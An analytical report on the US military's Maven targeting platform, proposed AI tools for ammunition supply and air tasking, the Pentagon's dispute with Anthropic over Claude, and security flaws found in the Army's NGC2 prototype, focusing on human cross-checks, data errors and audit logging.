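*XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* (Chabrier-Montijo, 2023) describes the first half of this path from the viewpoint of one of the corps' targeting officers. Detection algorithms from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the successor to the mapping agency in the Belgrade case, search ordinary and radar images for missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. Each detection appears immediately on a live map layer, where the whole staff can see it before anyone has vetted it. This does little harm if everyone treats the detection as unconfirmed,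 but it could do more if a route-planning tool used the same layer and diverted trucks around a lorry misidentified as a launcher.

Analysts and an artillery intelligence officer then compare the detection with standards the commander approved beforehand, including which targets matter most and how to attack them. Their decisions also go back to the developers, who use them as training data to improve the model. This is a sensible way to correct its mistakes, but if tired analysts regularly accepted lorries as launchers, later versions of the model would learn to do the same.

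An application called Target Workbench holds the accepted targets and puts them in order. In the demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user selects a target, and an algorithm ranks the available weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one and orders the strike. Some of the data for that choice comes from the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which the Army and Marine Corps use to control artillery. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that Maven gets information about firing units from AFATDS and sends target assignments and fire orders back to it once a person approves them. A wrong entry about a battery in AFATDS could therefore change which battery the algorithm recommends.

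Soldiers were using the link in the Middle East by early 2024. *138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence* (Lyddane, 2024) describes a five-person cell that worked next to a Maven field representative at an air operations centre in Qatar. After staff had validated a target against the commander's objective, the cell could send the data to AFATDS to generate a fire mission. Maven also let the cell pass information to the brigade's fire controllers in Jordan.

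People therefore decide at least twice, when they accept the detection and when they approve the strike. How much this protects against mistakes depends on the evidence they check. An analyst who opens a second image from a different sensor adds evidence, and Maven has made this easier. If the analyst, the officer choosing the weapon and the commander all rely on one label on one map, they are in the same position as the Belgrade reviewers.

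The Army is developing the Artillery Execution Suite to replace AFATDS, the last link in the chain. The U.S. Army's *Army's developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end to end fires thread* reports that in May 2025 the new software sent a mission to a rocket launcher, whose crew carried out a dry fire. The test is good evidence that an order can reach a launcher, though it reveals little about what happens when the order contains a mistake.

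### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted claim about Maven, that it let 20 people do work that took 2,000 in 2003, comes from Probasco. She wrote that the corps' cell of roughly 20 people had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff and is "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history". Probasco does not give the measure of performance, the number of targets or the rate of mistakes, and explains that details of a system in military use are not appropriate to publish.

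The two head counts may not cover the same jobs. The 20 people were the members of one cell, but the 2,000 could include people elsewhere who collected and analysed intelligence for a cell. The corps' cell also had outside help. At least 21 companies worked on Maven, and their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, teaching them the software and noting what needed fixing. Counting all these people would narrow the gap but seems very unlikely to close it.

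The conditions also differed. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while Scarlet Dragon progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. A real enemy might hide, jam sensors or park vehicles beside a hospital, which an inflatable tank in an open field does not test.

Later versions of the claim are firmer than the original. Army Times wrote that the 20 soldiers managed "the same workload". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000, while CSIS links the result to exercises in 2023 and 2024. All three rely on Probasco's 2024 study, so they count as one piece of evidence.

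The Iran war provides better evidence about speed. Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. CSIS says they struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. Neither figure comes with a count of the staff involved, and the totals do not show whether a strike hit a missile launcher or, as in Minab, a school.

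Probasco does not list the jobs of the 1,980 people, so the checks that were lost with them can only be inferred. Stanley has said that people used to move detections by hand from one system to another, and each transfer gave somebody a reason to look at the target again. People also had more time to look, because the corps used to plan strikes 24, 48 and 72 hours ahead, according to one of its officers, who spoke to Breaking Defense.

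Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the military to use such software much more widely, but they warn that officers may stop checking information because they assume that the system "already cross-checks everything". Leaders impressed by the savings may also cut people and time further. That would leave a headquarters less able to cope if the software failed, because 20 people with paper maps could not do the work of 2,000.

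Many people reviewed the Belgrade target, but most of them added nothing because they used the same data. Likewise, if much of the 2003 staff was copying and reconciling records, the corps may have lost fewer real checks than the drop in head count suggests. The head count matters less than whether someone among the remaining 20 looks at different evidence and has time to do it.

Army leaders want a firing unit to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. With twenty people, that would allow an average of 72 seconds of one person's time per decision, or 36 seconds each if two people must look at every target. Many dismissals will take less, which frees time for harder cases, but the average is still close to the minute or so that the Patriot crew had to identify the Tornado.

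### What one platform replaced

In March 2026 Stanley said that going from a detection to a strike had taken "about eight or nine systems" before Maven. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September the number was "six, eight, ten". These sound like rough recollections, and the two statements may not refer to the same systems. One of the older systems is the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System. Chabrier-Montijo writes that the corps does not use it because the system cannot process the increased flow of data.

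Maven replaced some manual work. Analysts had sometimes gathered printouts from terminals in different places, and Cukor estimated that they spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Other systems still run behind Maven's interface. AFATDS controls the guns, and the Air Force has separate software for writing its daily flying orders. A user may see one system, but an investigator would have to examine a satellite feed, a detection model, Palantir's software and an artillery program, each with a different supplier or owner.

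A shared record can prevent mistaken strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that when commands keep separate copies of a target list, one command can strike a place that another has already moved to the no-strike list. But on a shared platform, one failure can disrupt many functions. Since 7 July 2026, all Marine units have had to report their operations through an application inside Maven, which replaced situation reports that staff wrote and compiled by hand. If Maven went down, a headquarters that also used it for targeting would lose both its target list and its reports from the field.

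The new reports could also lose information even when the software works perfectly. Terrill (2026), in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*, explains that Marines now enter structured data in place of narrative text. Software can add up structured data in seconds, but Marines can record doubt on a form only if its designer included a field for it. The Belgrade target folder gave coordinates without the method used to derive them. A well-designed form could have required that method, but one without a field for it would have made the omission routine.

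### Testing something that keeps changing

Probasco describes a 90-day cycle for developing Maven in which companies changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and the soldiers' comments shaped the next version. A separate company, MORSE, ran continuous tests and evaluations. The corps sometimes gave several suppliers the same task and compared the results.

The soldiers also helped test the software. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, they noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. In other cases, operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. Patriot crews had not been trained to intervene in this way, and these interventions are probably the most reassuring evidence in Maven's history. But they depend on users who can recognise a good result, and an artillery corps that helped build the software may have more of those users than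 a command that has just started using it.

Maven changes often, which limits how long any test result stays valid. The version that matched the 2003 cell is several years old. The number of connections also makes testing difficult. According to CSIS, Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and it has added more since. Those sources form 15,931 possible pairs. In most pairs, the sources will never affect each other, but testers need to know where they do and to find any undeclared consumers.

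General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps during the early trials, judged progress by how efficiently the corps could target, and let the developers change course as often as they liked. This approach worked well for building something useful quickly, but it provides weaker evidence that the system is dependable, because errors that cancel out on the practice range may not do so elsewhere. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its wider effort to link command systems and had "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned".

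### Who supplies the platform

Maven deliberately used many suppliers in its early years. Palantir was a subcontractor at first, and the project at various times used two interface developers, two cloud providers and several makers of vision models. Palantir later became the main supplier of the interface and the software that moves work from one person to the next. Other companies can still provide sensors and models, but they now compete for places on Palantir's platform.

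According to a Marine Corps message quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, Maven is a "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial platform whose data and interfaces belong to the Defense Department. The Pentagon could therefore take its data to another supplier, but it would have to rebuild the applications and retrain the users. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, and in March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, reports that the Army began adding Maven to its command training the same month. These steps are all reasonable for a system that commanders value, but they also make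 changing supplier more expensive.

### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon's falling-out with the AI company Anthropic in 2026 tested how hard it is to change a supplier. Anthropic's Claude is a large language model, a type of AI trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions and write documents and code. It was the first model from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and CSIS says it had powered Maven's language-model functions until the dispute. The table separates those functions from others in Maven.

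| Function | Type of AI |
|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | Computer vision |
| Ranking weapons for a target | Recommendation algorithm |
| Analysing documents that users upload | Language model |
| Assistants with access to military information and tools | Language model |
| Functions that staff build without writing code | Language model |
| Searching the rules on sharing intelligence with allies | Language model |

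On this description, Maven could still detect a launcher and send its position to the artillery without Claude. Losing Claude would have a greater effect on the analysis and planning between those steps. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Without a published method, the fivefold figure is only a rough indication of how much users had come to rely on the models.

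The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over Claude's terms of use, not its accuracy. While renegotiating a 2025 contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of the model. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which requires defence contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results by mid-2026. According to press reports, US forces used Claude through Maven in the Iran war.

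Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, admitted that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply turn on other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their models on classified networks. When CSIS published its explainer, around June 2026, it was still unclear which of them, if any, would replace Claude in Maven. In March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had said that its products would "probably" work with other language models in future.

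Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic, meaning that it can run with different models. This solves the problem of connecting a new model, but does not guarantee that a function will behave the same way afterwards because, as Sculley and colleagues wrote, changing anything changes everything. Suppose an officer has built a function that uses patrol reports to list the roads that are safe for fuel trucks. Claude might leave out any road that the reports do not mention, while its successor lists it as safe. Both models might score equally well on a general reading test. Someone would have to rerun this function on old reports to notice the difference, and the officer who built it may have moved to another post.

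CSIS describes the work of connecting new models but does not mention retesting the functions that used Claude. The Pentagon may have done such tests in secret. Outsiders are unlikely to learn more soon. In November 2026 the office that oversees Maven became the Super Intelligence Office. Experts interviewed in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) urged the Pentagon to publish the kind of information the office used to provide.

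Michael promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model. Using several would protect it against another contract dispute or a supplier's failure, but less so against mistakes, since models from different companies often get the same questions wrong. Using several would also make technical attribution harder unless Maven recorded which model and version produced each answer. An investigator who asks the current model to repeat a recommendation that Claude made in March may get a different one, which would not explain why the first was wrong.

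## Joining ammunition supply and air tasking to targeting

Artillery that fires more often runs out of ammunition sooner. In July 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed two systems that would use software like Maven, one to keep Army artillery units supplied with ammunition and the other to plan the military's daily air strikes. They write that these systems "do not exist", though the armed forces may be developing some of the parts, and that secrecy limited what they could learn about current software.

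They chose these jobs because each takes many people a long time and delays other operations. They report no trial. They base their case on the claim that Maven let 20 people do the work of 2,000, and on the success of parcel companies such as FedEx and UPS, which schedule huge numbers of deliveries every day.

### From a target list to a truckload of shells

Army staff keep artillery supplied in four steps.

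| Step | What staff do now | What software would do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Estimate needs from planned targets, the enemy and the pace of operations | Read the planned targets from Maven |
| Stock reports | Collect each unit's figures for ammunition held, used and needed | Bring digital reports into Maven in near-real time |
| Order | Check the reports, find out what supply points hold and write the order | Keep a draft order up to date for a commander to approve |
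| Distribution | Arrange trucks, crews and routes with every unit involved | Plan deliveries on a live map of roads and threats |

Maven already holds the list of planned targets, but the list does not show how many shells they require. Payne and Tan want to add the tables that staff use to work out the type and number of munitions each target needs. Planners would then see this requirement before committing to a target. This would improve on the corps' earlier assumption that every unit fires its full ammunition allowance every day.

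Logisticians can also make this link without new software. *Black on Ammunition, Green on Forecasting* describes an exercise in which Jackson was the logistics officer for the 2nd Infantry Division's artillery. Jackson's section attended the targeting meetings and forecast ammunition use up to 96 hours ahead, based on the firing that staff expected in each phase. The forecast showed a need for resupply two days earlier than a flat daily rate would have. This is one officer's account of a single exercise, but it supports the idea that planned targets are a better guide to ammunition needs than an average rate.

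The third step would change the most. A simple version of the software could add up the rounds needed for all planned targets, then subtract those the battery holds and those already on their way. Suppose the targets need 240 rounds, the battery has 100 and a truck is bringing 60. The software would draft an order for 80. If staff then added five targets at four rounds each, the draft would rise to 100 immediately, and a commander could review and send it without waiting for more telephone calls.

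This works only if the software updates the target list and the stock record together. Suppose that, before anyone adds those five targets, the battery fires 40 rounds at targets already on the list. It has 40 fewer rounds but needs 40 fewer, so the order should stay at 80. If the software updates the stock but leaves the finished targets on the list, the order rises to 120. The battery would then receive 40 rounds too many, even though the firing log and the stock figure were both accurate.

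Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want distribution planners to have a map that combines road conditions, obstacles and enemy threats. Army engineers are already developing such tools. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to produce a delivery plan in minutes, which would let staff react faster or compare more options. They acknowledge that UPS does not deliver off-road or under attack. An ammunition order also differs from a UPS delivery because it depends on somebody's judgement about what is at a location and whether it will still be there when the shells arrive.

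### Unreliable stock reports

The second step depends on logistics status reports (LOGSTATs), in which units list their supplies and what they expect to need over the next 24 to 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. In *The Trouble with LOGSTATs* (2025), Barron, an Army major who trains logistics units at Fort Irwin in California, attributes this partly to platoons that run out of time to count their stock and report "No change", and to staff further up who often combine the reports and pass them on without analysing them.

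In Barron's example, each battalion in a brigade asks for 5,000 gallons of fuel that it has no room to store. The brigade then requests more than 15,000 unneeded gallons from its division, which puts four large tankers and eight soldiers on the road. Each battalion's support company also sends out an extra fuel truck. Staff could have prevented this by phoning the units whose reports did not match the forecasts.

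Reports also take time to travel up the chain of command. In Breaking Defense's *Army's Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026), Major Brandon Rose of the XVIII Airborne Corps said logistics data could be 18 to 24 hours old, and inaccurate, by the time it reached a corps. The corps was looking at encrypted devices that would let companies of soldiers send figures to Maven faster. The Army's software developers are also developing LOG TAK, a digital version of the reports.

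Faster reporting should help with old figures and copying mistakes, but it will not help much when a platoon reports "No change" without counting its stock. Barron thinks the larger problem is that units do not clearly understand what to report. For example, one unit may count ration packs as used once it has handed them out, while another still counts them as stock.

The same colour code can mean different things to different staffs. In Jackson's exercise, logisticians called a unit "black" when it had less than half its full supply of ammunition. The artillery headquarters treated that halfway point as 100 per cent and used "black" only when nothing was left. A unit with 45 per cent of its full supply was therefore black to the logisticians but at 90 per cent on the artillery's scale. People who know both scales can sort this out in conversation. If a shared database stored only the colour,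 a planning tool could send an emergency convoy to a unit that the artillery considered well stocked.

Barron's remedy is to check reports and forecasts against each other. This works because soldiers count the stock and staff separately estimate how much a unit will use. If software calculated both figures from the same firing log, a missing entry could make both wrong, so their agreement would be little evidence that they were right. An occasional count of the actual shells would still provide an independent check.

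The connection also needs work. In the corps' first trial, in May 2025, Payne and Tan found that the link to the artillery software kept failing because the terminal's network address changed. In August the link lasted for the whole exercise, but connecting several terminals at different levels of command was left for later. They hope a battery's firing could one day automatically prompt a factory to make more ammunition, though a mistake at the gun could then affect production too.

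### When supply changes the battle plan

Ammunition shortages already affect where units move. During Jackson's exercise, the division unexpectedly had important rockets rationed below its daily needs. Its artillery headquarters planned to use its longer-range guided M30 rockets first. When those ran out, the launchers would move closer to the enemy and use the shorter-range M26A2.

The headquarters also considered a third rocket, the M31, which needed a more exact target location to have the same effect. Staff could use the M30 with a six- to eight-digit map reference, which identifies a square between 100 and 10 metres wide, but the M31 required a ten-digit reference, which identifies a one-metre square. A shortage of one rocket could therefore mean moving launchers towards the front or making the work of the division's intelligence staff much harder.

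In the exercise, officers discussed these choices at several meetings. If planning software read the stock figures directly, it could propose the same move within minutes of a shortage. That would be useful in a real shortage, but if someone had forgotten to record a delivery, the software could propose moving launchers into greater danger unnecessarily.

### An invented example with 20 duplicate targets

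In an imaginary example, First Battery has no shells left, Second Battery has 380, and the nearest supply point has 320. Before an attack, a targeting tool lists 100 vehicles for First Battery to hit, at four shells each.

Twenty of the entries are duplicates, because two drones reported the same vehicles at positions 40 metres apart and the tool merges reports only when they are within 25 metres of each other. There are only 80 vehicles, which need 320 rounds. The supply tool then fills the order, and a planning tool gives the main task in the attack to the battery with more shells.

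| Tool | Input | Result | Result without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | 100 entries, four rounds each | Demand for 400 rounds | Demand for 320 rounds |
| Supply | Demand for 400, with 320 at the supply point | Takes the other 80 from Second Battery | Takes nothing from Second Battery |
| Planning | First Battery has 400 and Second Battery has 300 | Main task goes to First Battery | Main task goes to Second Battery, which has 380 to First Battery's 320 |

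Moving 80 rounds changes the gap between the batteries by 160, which is enough to reverse the choice. Yet each tool handled its inputs correctly, so all three could pass separate tests. A hundred entries at four rounds each do add up to 400, the supply tool met the demand it received, and First Battery did have more shells when the planning tool compared the batteries. Even the 25-metre rule is defensible, because a wider limit might merge two launchers parked side by side and leave the battery without shells for one of them.

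The best time to check for duplicates is before the target list becomes a demand for ammunition. An analyst could compare the images of similar vehicles that are close together. If the analyst misses the duplicates, a logistics officer has another chance to catch them when the supply tool proposes taking shells from Second Battery, which is unusual enough to justify a telephone call. The officer could ask intelligence staff how many vehicles they expected in the area, provided their estimate did not come from the same target list.

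The draft order would need to show the commander that 20 pairs of entries were suspiciously close together. If it showed only 100 targets and 400 rounds, the commander would learn little, because the multiplication is correct. A later check of the stock would not help either, because soldiers would count exactly 400 shells at First Battery and 300 at Second Battery.

If an analyst merges the duplicates an hour later, the draft order immediately falls to 320, an advantage over a spreadsheet emailed to several offices. But if the order has already gone out, trucks may be carrying Second Battery's shells away and commanders may have issued their plans. The correction must then reach the drivers and planners as well as the order.

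If nobody notices, First Battery may fire all 400 rounds, using eight rounds instead of four on each of 20 vehicles. Its consumption would match the forecast, so a later review might record the forecast as a success. To find the mistake, an investigator would need the original target list, the drone reports and the time of each change. If the system had kept only a corrected list of 80 targets, the order for 400 rounds would look like an error in the supply tool.

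### The 72-hour air cycle

Planning air strikes involves many more connections. An air operations centre may have to plan for hundreds of targets a day. Each strike needs suitable weapons, an aircraft that can carry them and a crew, and may also need escorts, jamming aircraft and refuelling tankers. The centre's main product is the air tasking order, which sets out all missions for a 24-hour period.

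Planning usually starts 72 hours before that period. The table follows the timeline that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco take from US military doctrine.

| Stage | Hours before flying starts | What planners do | Proposed role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | Turn the commander's aims into directions for the air campaign | Outside this proposal |
| Target development | 60–36 | Propose and rank targets | Keep one current list and its evidence available to every command |
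| Choosing weapons | 48–18, together with allocation | Match targets with weapons and aircraft units | Gather the data, while experienced people choose |
| Allocation | 48–18, together with choosing weapons | Schedule strike aircraft, escorts and tankers | Calculate schedules for people to review |
| Producing the order | 18–12 | Add call signs, radio frequencies, refuelling times and airspace rules | Generate the documents and versions for allies |
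| Execution | 0, then for 24 hours | Fly the missions and adjust to events | Outside this proposal |
| Assessment | During and after the flights | Judge the results and inform the next target list | Help read mission reports and assess damage |

The paper presents allocation as the best job for software. If a commander adds a target after the list closes at 36 hours, planners may have to take an aircraft from another mission. Its tanker and escorts may then be in the wrong place, and moving them affects other missions. Software can work through these changes and offer several schedules. The paper estimates that allocation, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, might take only a few hours including human review.

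One of the authors saw this problem during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its commander, General Tommy Franks, was repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days for strikes on a few dozen targets that had become urgent. Planners had already studied the targets but could not easily fit them into the next day's order.

The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016), an older statement of its doctrine, gives time and distance as another reason for the long cycle. Ground crews must prepare aircraft, aircrews must plan their missions, and some must fly from distant bases. The document also rejects the idea that every request needs three or four days' notice, because aircraft can hit some unexpected targets within minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reply that only a few aircraft are on call for such strikes. Their reply holds when there are dozens of targets, but aircraft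 would still take just as long to prepare.

They write that AI could speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. These steps are target development, the joint stage of choosing weapons and allocating aircraft, and producing the order. Their listed durations add up to 60 hours, but the first two overlap by 12 hours, so together the steps take 48 hours of actual time. Even if software finished them instantly, the cycle on this timeline would still take 24 hours, with 12 for guidance at the start and 12 between the finished order and the first flights.

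The U.S. Air Force's current manual for air operations centres (2024) also allows the 72-hour planning cycle to vary between operations. A commander could use better software to shorten the cycle, or keep its length and let staff change the target list later in the cycle. The second option would make the air force more responsive without reducing crews' preparation time.

The Air Force's 2016 doctrine describes at least five air tasking orders in progress at any time, one each in strategy, detailed planning, production, execution and assessment. If a squadron's records listed ten missiles it did not have, planners could assign them in the order they were finishing and again in the next one. Assessment also affects later orders. If staff wrongly record an air-defence site as destroyed, they may leave it off the next target list, and crews may fly past it without knowing it still works.

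### Two pilots and a missing qualification

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think getting the data will be harder than writing the software. In their example, a target needs four JASSM-ERs, a type of long-range cruise missile. The planning software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available F-35s that can each carry two missiles. The squadron can do the job only if the pilots have a specific qualification to use this weapon. If the system does not record this, someone must ask the squadron.

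If the software treats a pilot with no qualification record as qualified, it may assign a crew that cannot carry out the strike. If it treats such pilots as unqualified, it may reject two qualified pilots and take aircraft from another squadron, along with their tankers. The safest design would mark the qualification as unknown and prompt a person to check it before other assignments depend on it.

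Planners can also learn things by telephone that nobody thought to put in a database. A squadron officer who confirms the pilots' qualifications might mention that one aircraft has developed a fault. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to remove most of the calls that planners make when matching weapons with aircraft. They are probably right that planners spend too long on these calls, but it would be sensible to keep them for unusual weapons and last-minute changes.

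Most of the missing information exists in squadrons, depots and transport companies, often in local spreadsheets. Its owners worry that outsiders will misunderstand it or find mistakes in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call these worries reasonable but want the owners to help connect the data instead of withholding it. The conflicting meanings of "black" show why the owners' help is necessary. A Pentagon review called for common data standards as early as 2006. Since then the armed forces have become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of units, but have made little progress in sharing data on ammunition, trucks and pilots' qualifications.

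### Spreadsheets and shared mistakes

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that their proposal has dangers besides the loss of cross-checking. People may trust a computer's answer too much, and the data may be incomplete or very different from the AI's training data. Some image-recognition tools report high confidence even when they are wrong, and users usually get no automatic warning of such failures. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also accept that people understand the weaknesses of current methods better than those of the new systems.

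They reply that current methods already cause serious mistakes. Air planners build much of the target list in Excel and PowerPoint. In theory they can all edit one master copy, but secrecy rules and poor communications often force commands to work on separate copies. One command can then attack a place that another has moved to the no-strike list. A shared record can prevent this mistake.

This is a strong argument against keeping the spreadsheets, but it addresses only some of the risks. In the duplicate-target example, every tool used the latest version of the same list, so there was no version error to remove, and sharing the list helped the mistake spread. Separate copies sometimes differ, which can prompt someone to ask why. Still, using one current list and having someone check important entries against evidence from another source is better than keeping bad copies for that reason.

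Some separate copies would remain even with a shared system, because secrecy rules would still apply and an enemy could still disrupt communications. At the 2026 exercise that Breaking Defense covered, officers were still testing ways to send data over poor connections. Major Rose described moving information between networks of different secrecy levels, including allies' networks, as a continual problem. A headquarters that lost its connection might keep working from the last list it received. Unless the screen clearly showed the list's age, staff could trust an old copy more than they trusted a spreadsheet.

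The paper suggests several ways to limit the risks, including clearer screens, certified operators and continuous testing. It proposes using language models only for narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of orders for allies. But an error in a narrow job can still have wide effects. If a model wrongly removed a restricted area from an ally's copy of the airspace rules, the ally's pilots could fly into it while following their orders.

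Nobody has published a comparison of how many mistakes the old and new methods let through. Exercise organisers could make one using planted errors, which could also have tested the Belgrade reviewers. They could give the same faulty data to a team using spreadsheets and a team using the new software, then count the mistakes in each team's final orders.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also recommend introducing the tools in command centres during real operations, so that users and developers can learn from them. Real operations would expose problems that an exercise might miss, but the first users would rely on forecasts with no record of accuracy. They could run the new tools beside the existing process at first and investigate every difference in the results before sending an order. This would delay the savings in staff, because people would do the work both ways.

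## The US Army's common data layer

The proposed systems for ammunition supply and air planning need data that batteries, depots and squadrons still keep in separate places. The US Army is trying to bring its own data together through Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), NGC2 replaces separate systems for functions such as artillery fire, logistics and airspace with applications that share data across all of them. The Army designed NGC2 around shared data from the start, whereas Maven took on that role over time.

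In September 2025 an Army official judged an early version of NGC2 so insecure that the Army had to treat it as "very high risk". The Army says it dealt with the faults, and in July 2026 it declared NGC2 ready for wider use, but it has published little evidence for either claim.

### Four layers and several suppliers

In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril, a company that makes drones and military software, 11 months and $99.6 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) describes a "technology stack" of four layers. The table's last column applies these layers to the imaginary artillery battery whose software mistook a farm lorry for a rocket launcher.

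| Layer | What it contains | What a fault could do to the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Satellite links, private 5G and ground links | Leave it working from the last data it received |
| Infrastructure | Servers and other computing equipment | Stop every application on the failed machine |
| Data | Shared records and the software that moves and converts them | Give several applications the same wrong position |
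| Applications | Tools for artillery, supply, planning and other work | Produce one bad answer, which other tools may use |

The Army first tried two versions of the data layer. In September 2025 it awarded Lockheed Martin $26 million to build one for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii that would run on the division's existing communications equipment. On 22 June 2026 it announced a single baseline for both the 25th and 4th Divisions. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) names Anduril as the leader. Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry move data between devices at the front and distant data centres. A third company, Raft, provides registries of the available data and services, tools that convert data between formats, and links between separate stores. Lockheed Martin has no named part in the baseline but still leads the 25th Division's overall version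 of NGC2, as Anduril does for the 4th. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) also lists Striveworks among the baseline's builders.

The common data layer is therefore many linked stores, not one database. A battery that loses its satellite link keeps a local copy while the copy at headquarters changes. When the link returns, software must choose between conflicting versions. If it kept whichever report arrived last, a position report delayed an hour by jamming could replace a newer one.

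Raft's part could help with undeclared consumers, which are systems that use data without its owner's knowledge. If the registry is complete, engineers can look up which applications use a record before they change it. The conversion tools carry more risk, because a mistake in converting map coordinates would give every application that relied on the conversion the same wrong position.

Joseph Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control modernisation, said at a 2025 conference that soldiers are "not interested in the finger-pointing" when products from different vendors don't work together. Putting one company in charge of the baseline should reduce those arguments. After an accident, investigators would still need to know whether the position data was old when Lattice delivered it, was altered by a conversion tool or was misread by an application. They could find out only if the software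 had recorded each step.

### The memo of 5 September 2025

Seven weeks after the Army announced Anduril's award, Gabriele Chiulli wrote an internal memo on the prototype. Chiulli was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer and the prototype's authorising official, the person who decides whether the Army can accept a system's security risks. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters report (Stone, 2025), describes the memo's three main findings. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. The platform did not log what users did. It also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security.

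Breaking Defense published the story first. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight. Chiulli was assessing how likely it was that an adversary could gain lasting, undetectable access. The press accounts mention no actual break-in, but without logs the Army would have had trouble ruling one out.

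The Army's old, separate systems limited the damage from a stolen password, though mostly by accident. An intruder who got into the ammunition system could see only ammunition data. Combining the data removes that protection unless designers add rules about who may see what.

Those rules are hard to write because the functions need each other's data. A logistics officer must know how many shells the planned targets require, but not which informant reported the targets. Software could pass on only the total, but a spy who saw a sudden demand for 5,000 shells in one valley, together with fuel deliveries and new bridging equipment, would know where the next attack was coming. Anyone with access to all the data can combine such details, even if none of them is very secret.

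Permission to change data is more dangerous than permission to read it. Chiulli warned that users could "access and misuse" classified information, but it is unclear from the published extracts whether they could also alter any record they could open. If so, someone with a supply clerk's account might have changed a target's recorded location or cleared a battery's ammunition record.

**Logs.** If a battery's recorded stock falls overnight from 400 shells to 40, the cause could be a gunner's typing error, an application fault, a disloyal soldier or an intruder with a stolen password. The new figure would be the same in each case, but a log of the time, the account and the old figure would quickly narrow the possibilities. Without a log, an investigator could still question everyone on an old ammunition system with a dozen users, but a platform open to a whole division could have thousands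 of users and dozens of applications.

Investigators also need to know who read the wrong figure. If a targeting tool used it to choose another battery and a planning tool used it to reroute trucks, correcting the stock record would not reverse either decision. Investigators could use a read log to identify which officers to warn. The log would also help them establish later what an officer had seen before approving a strike, which matters for legal as well as technical attribution.

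Repairing a software flaw does not recover actions that went unrecorded before the repair. If an application changes records through its own account, even a good log may list only the application and not the person using it. If a vehicle's crew share one tablet that stays logged in, the log may not show which of them acted.

Among other companies' applications, one had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more had over 200 possible flaws each that still needed assessment. Those three were not necessarily less secure, because automatic scans often produce duplicates and false alarms.

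The security of a shared platform depends on the number of applications as well as their quality. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 40 applications has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can find and use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one application has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. A buyer therefore cannot judge the platform by its average application. If access is unrestricted, an attacker who gets in through a weak radio tool can reach the target list, and if there are no logs, the intrusion may never be detected.

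### Which faults did the Army fix?

Anduril told Reuters that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the company had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Palantir's statement may be true without contradicting Chiulli, who rated the platform together with the applications it hosted.

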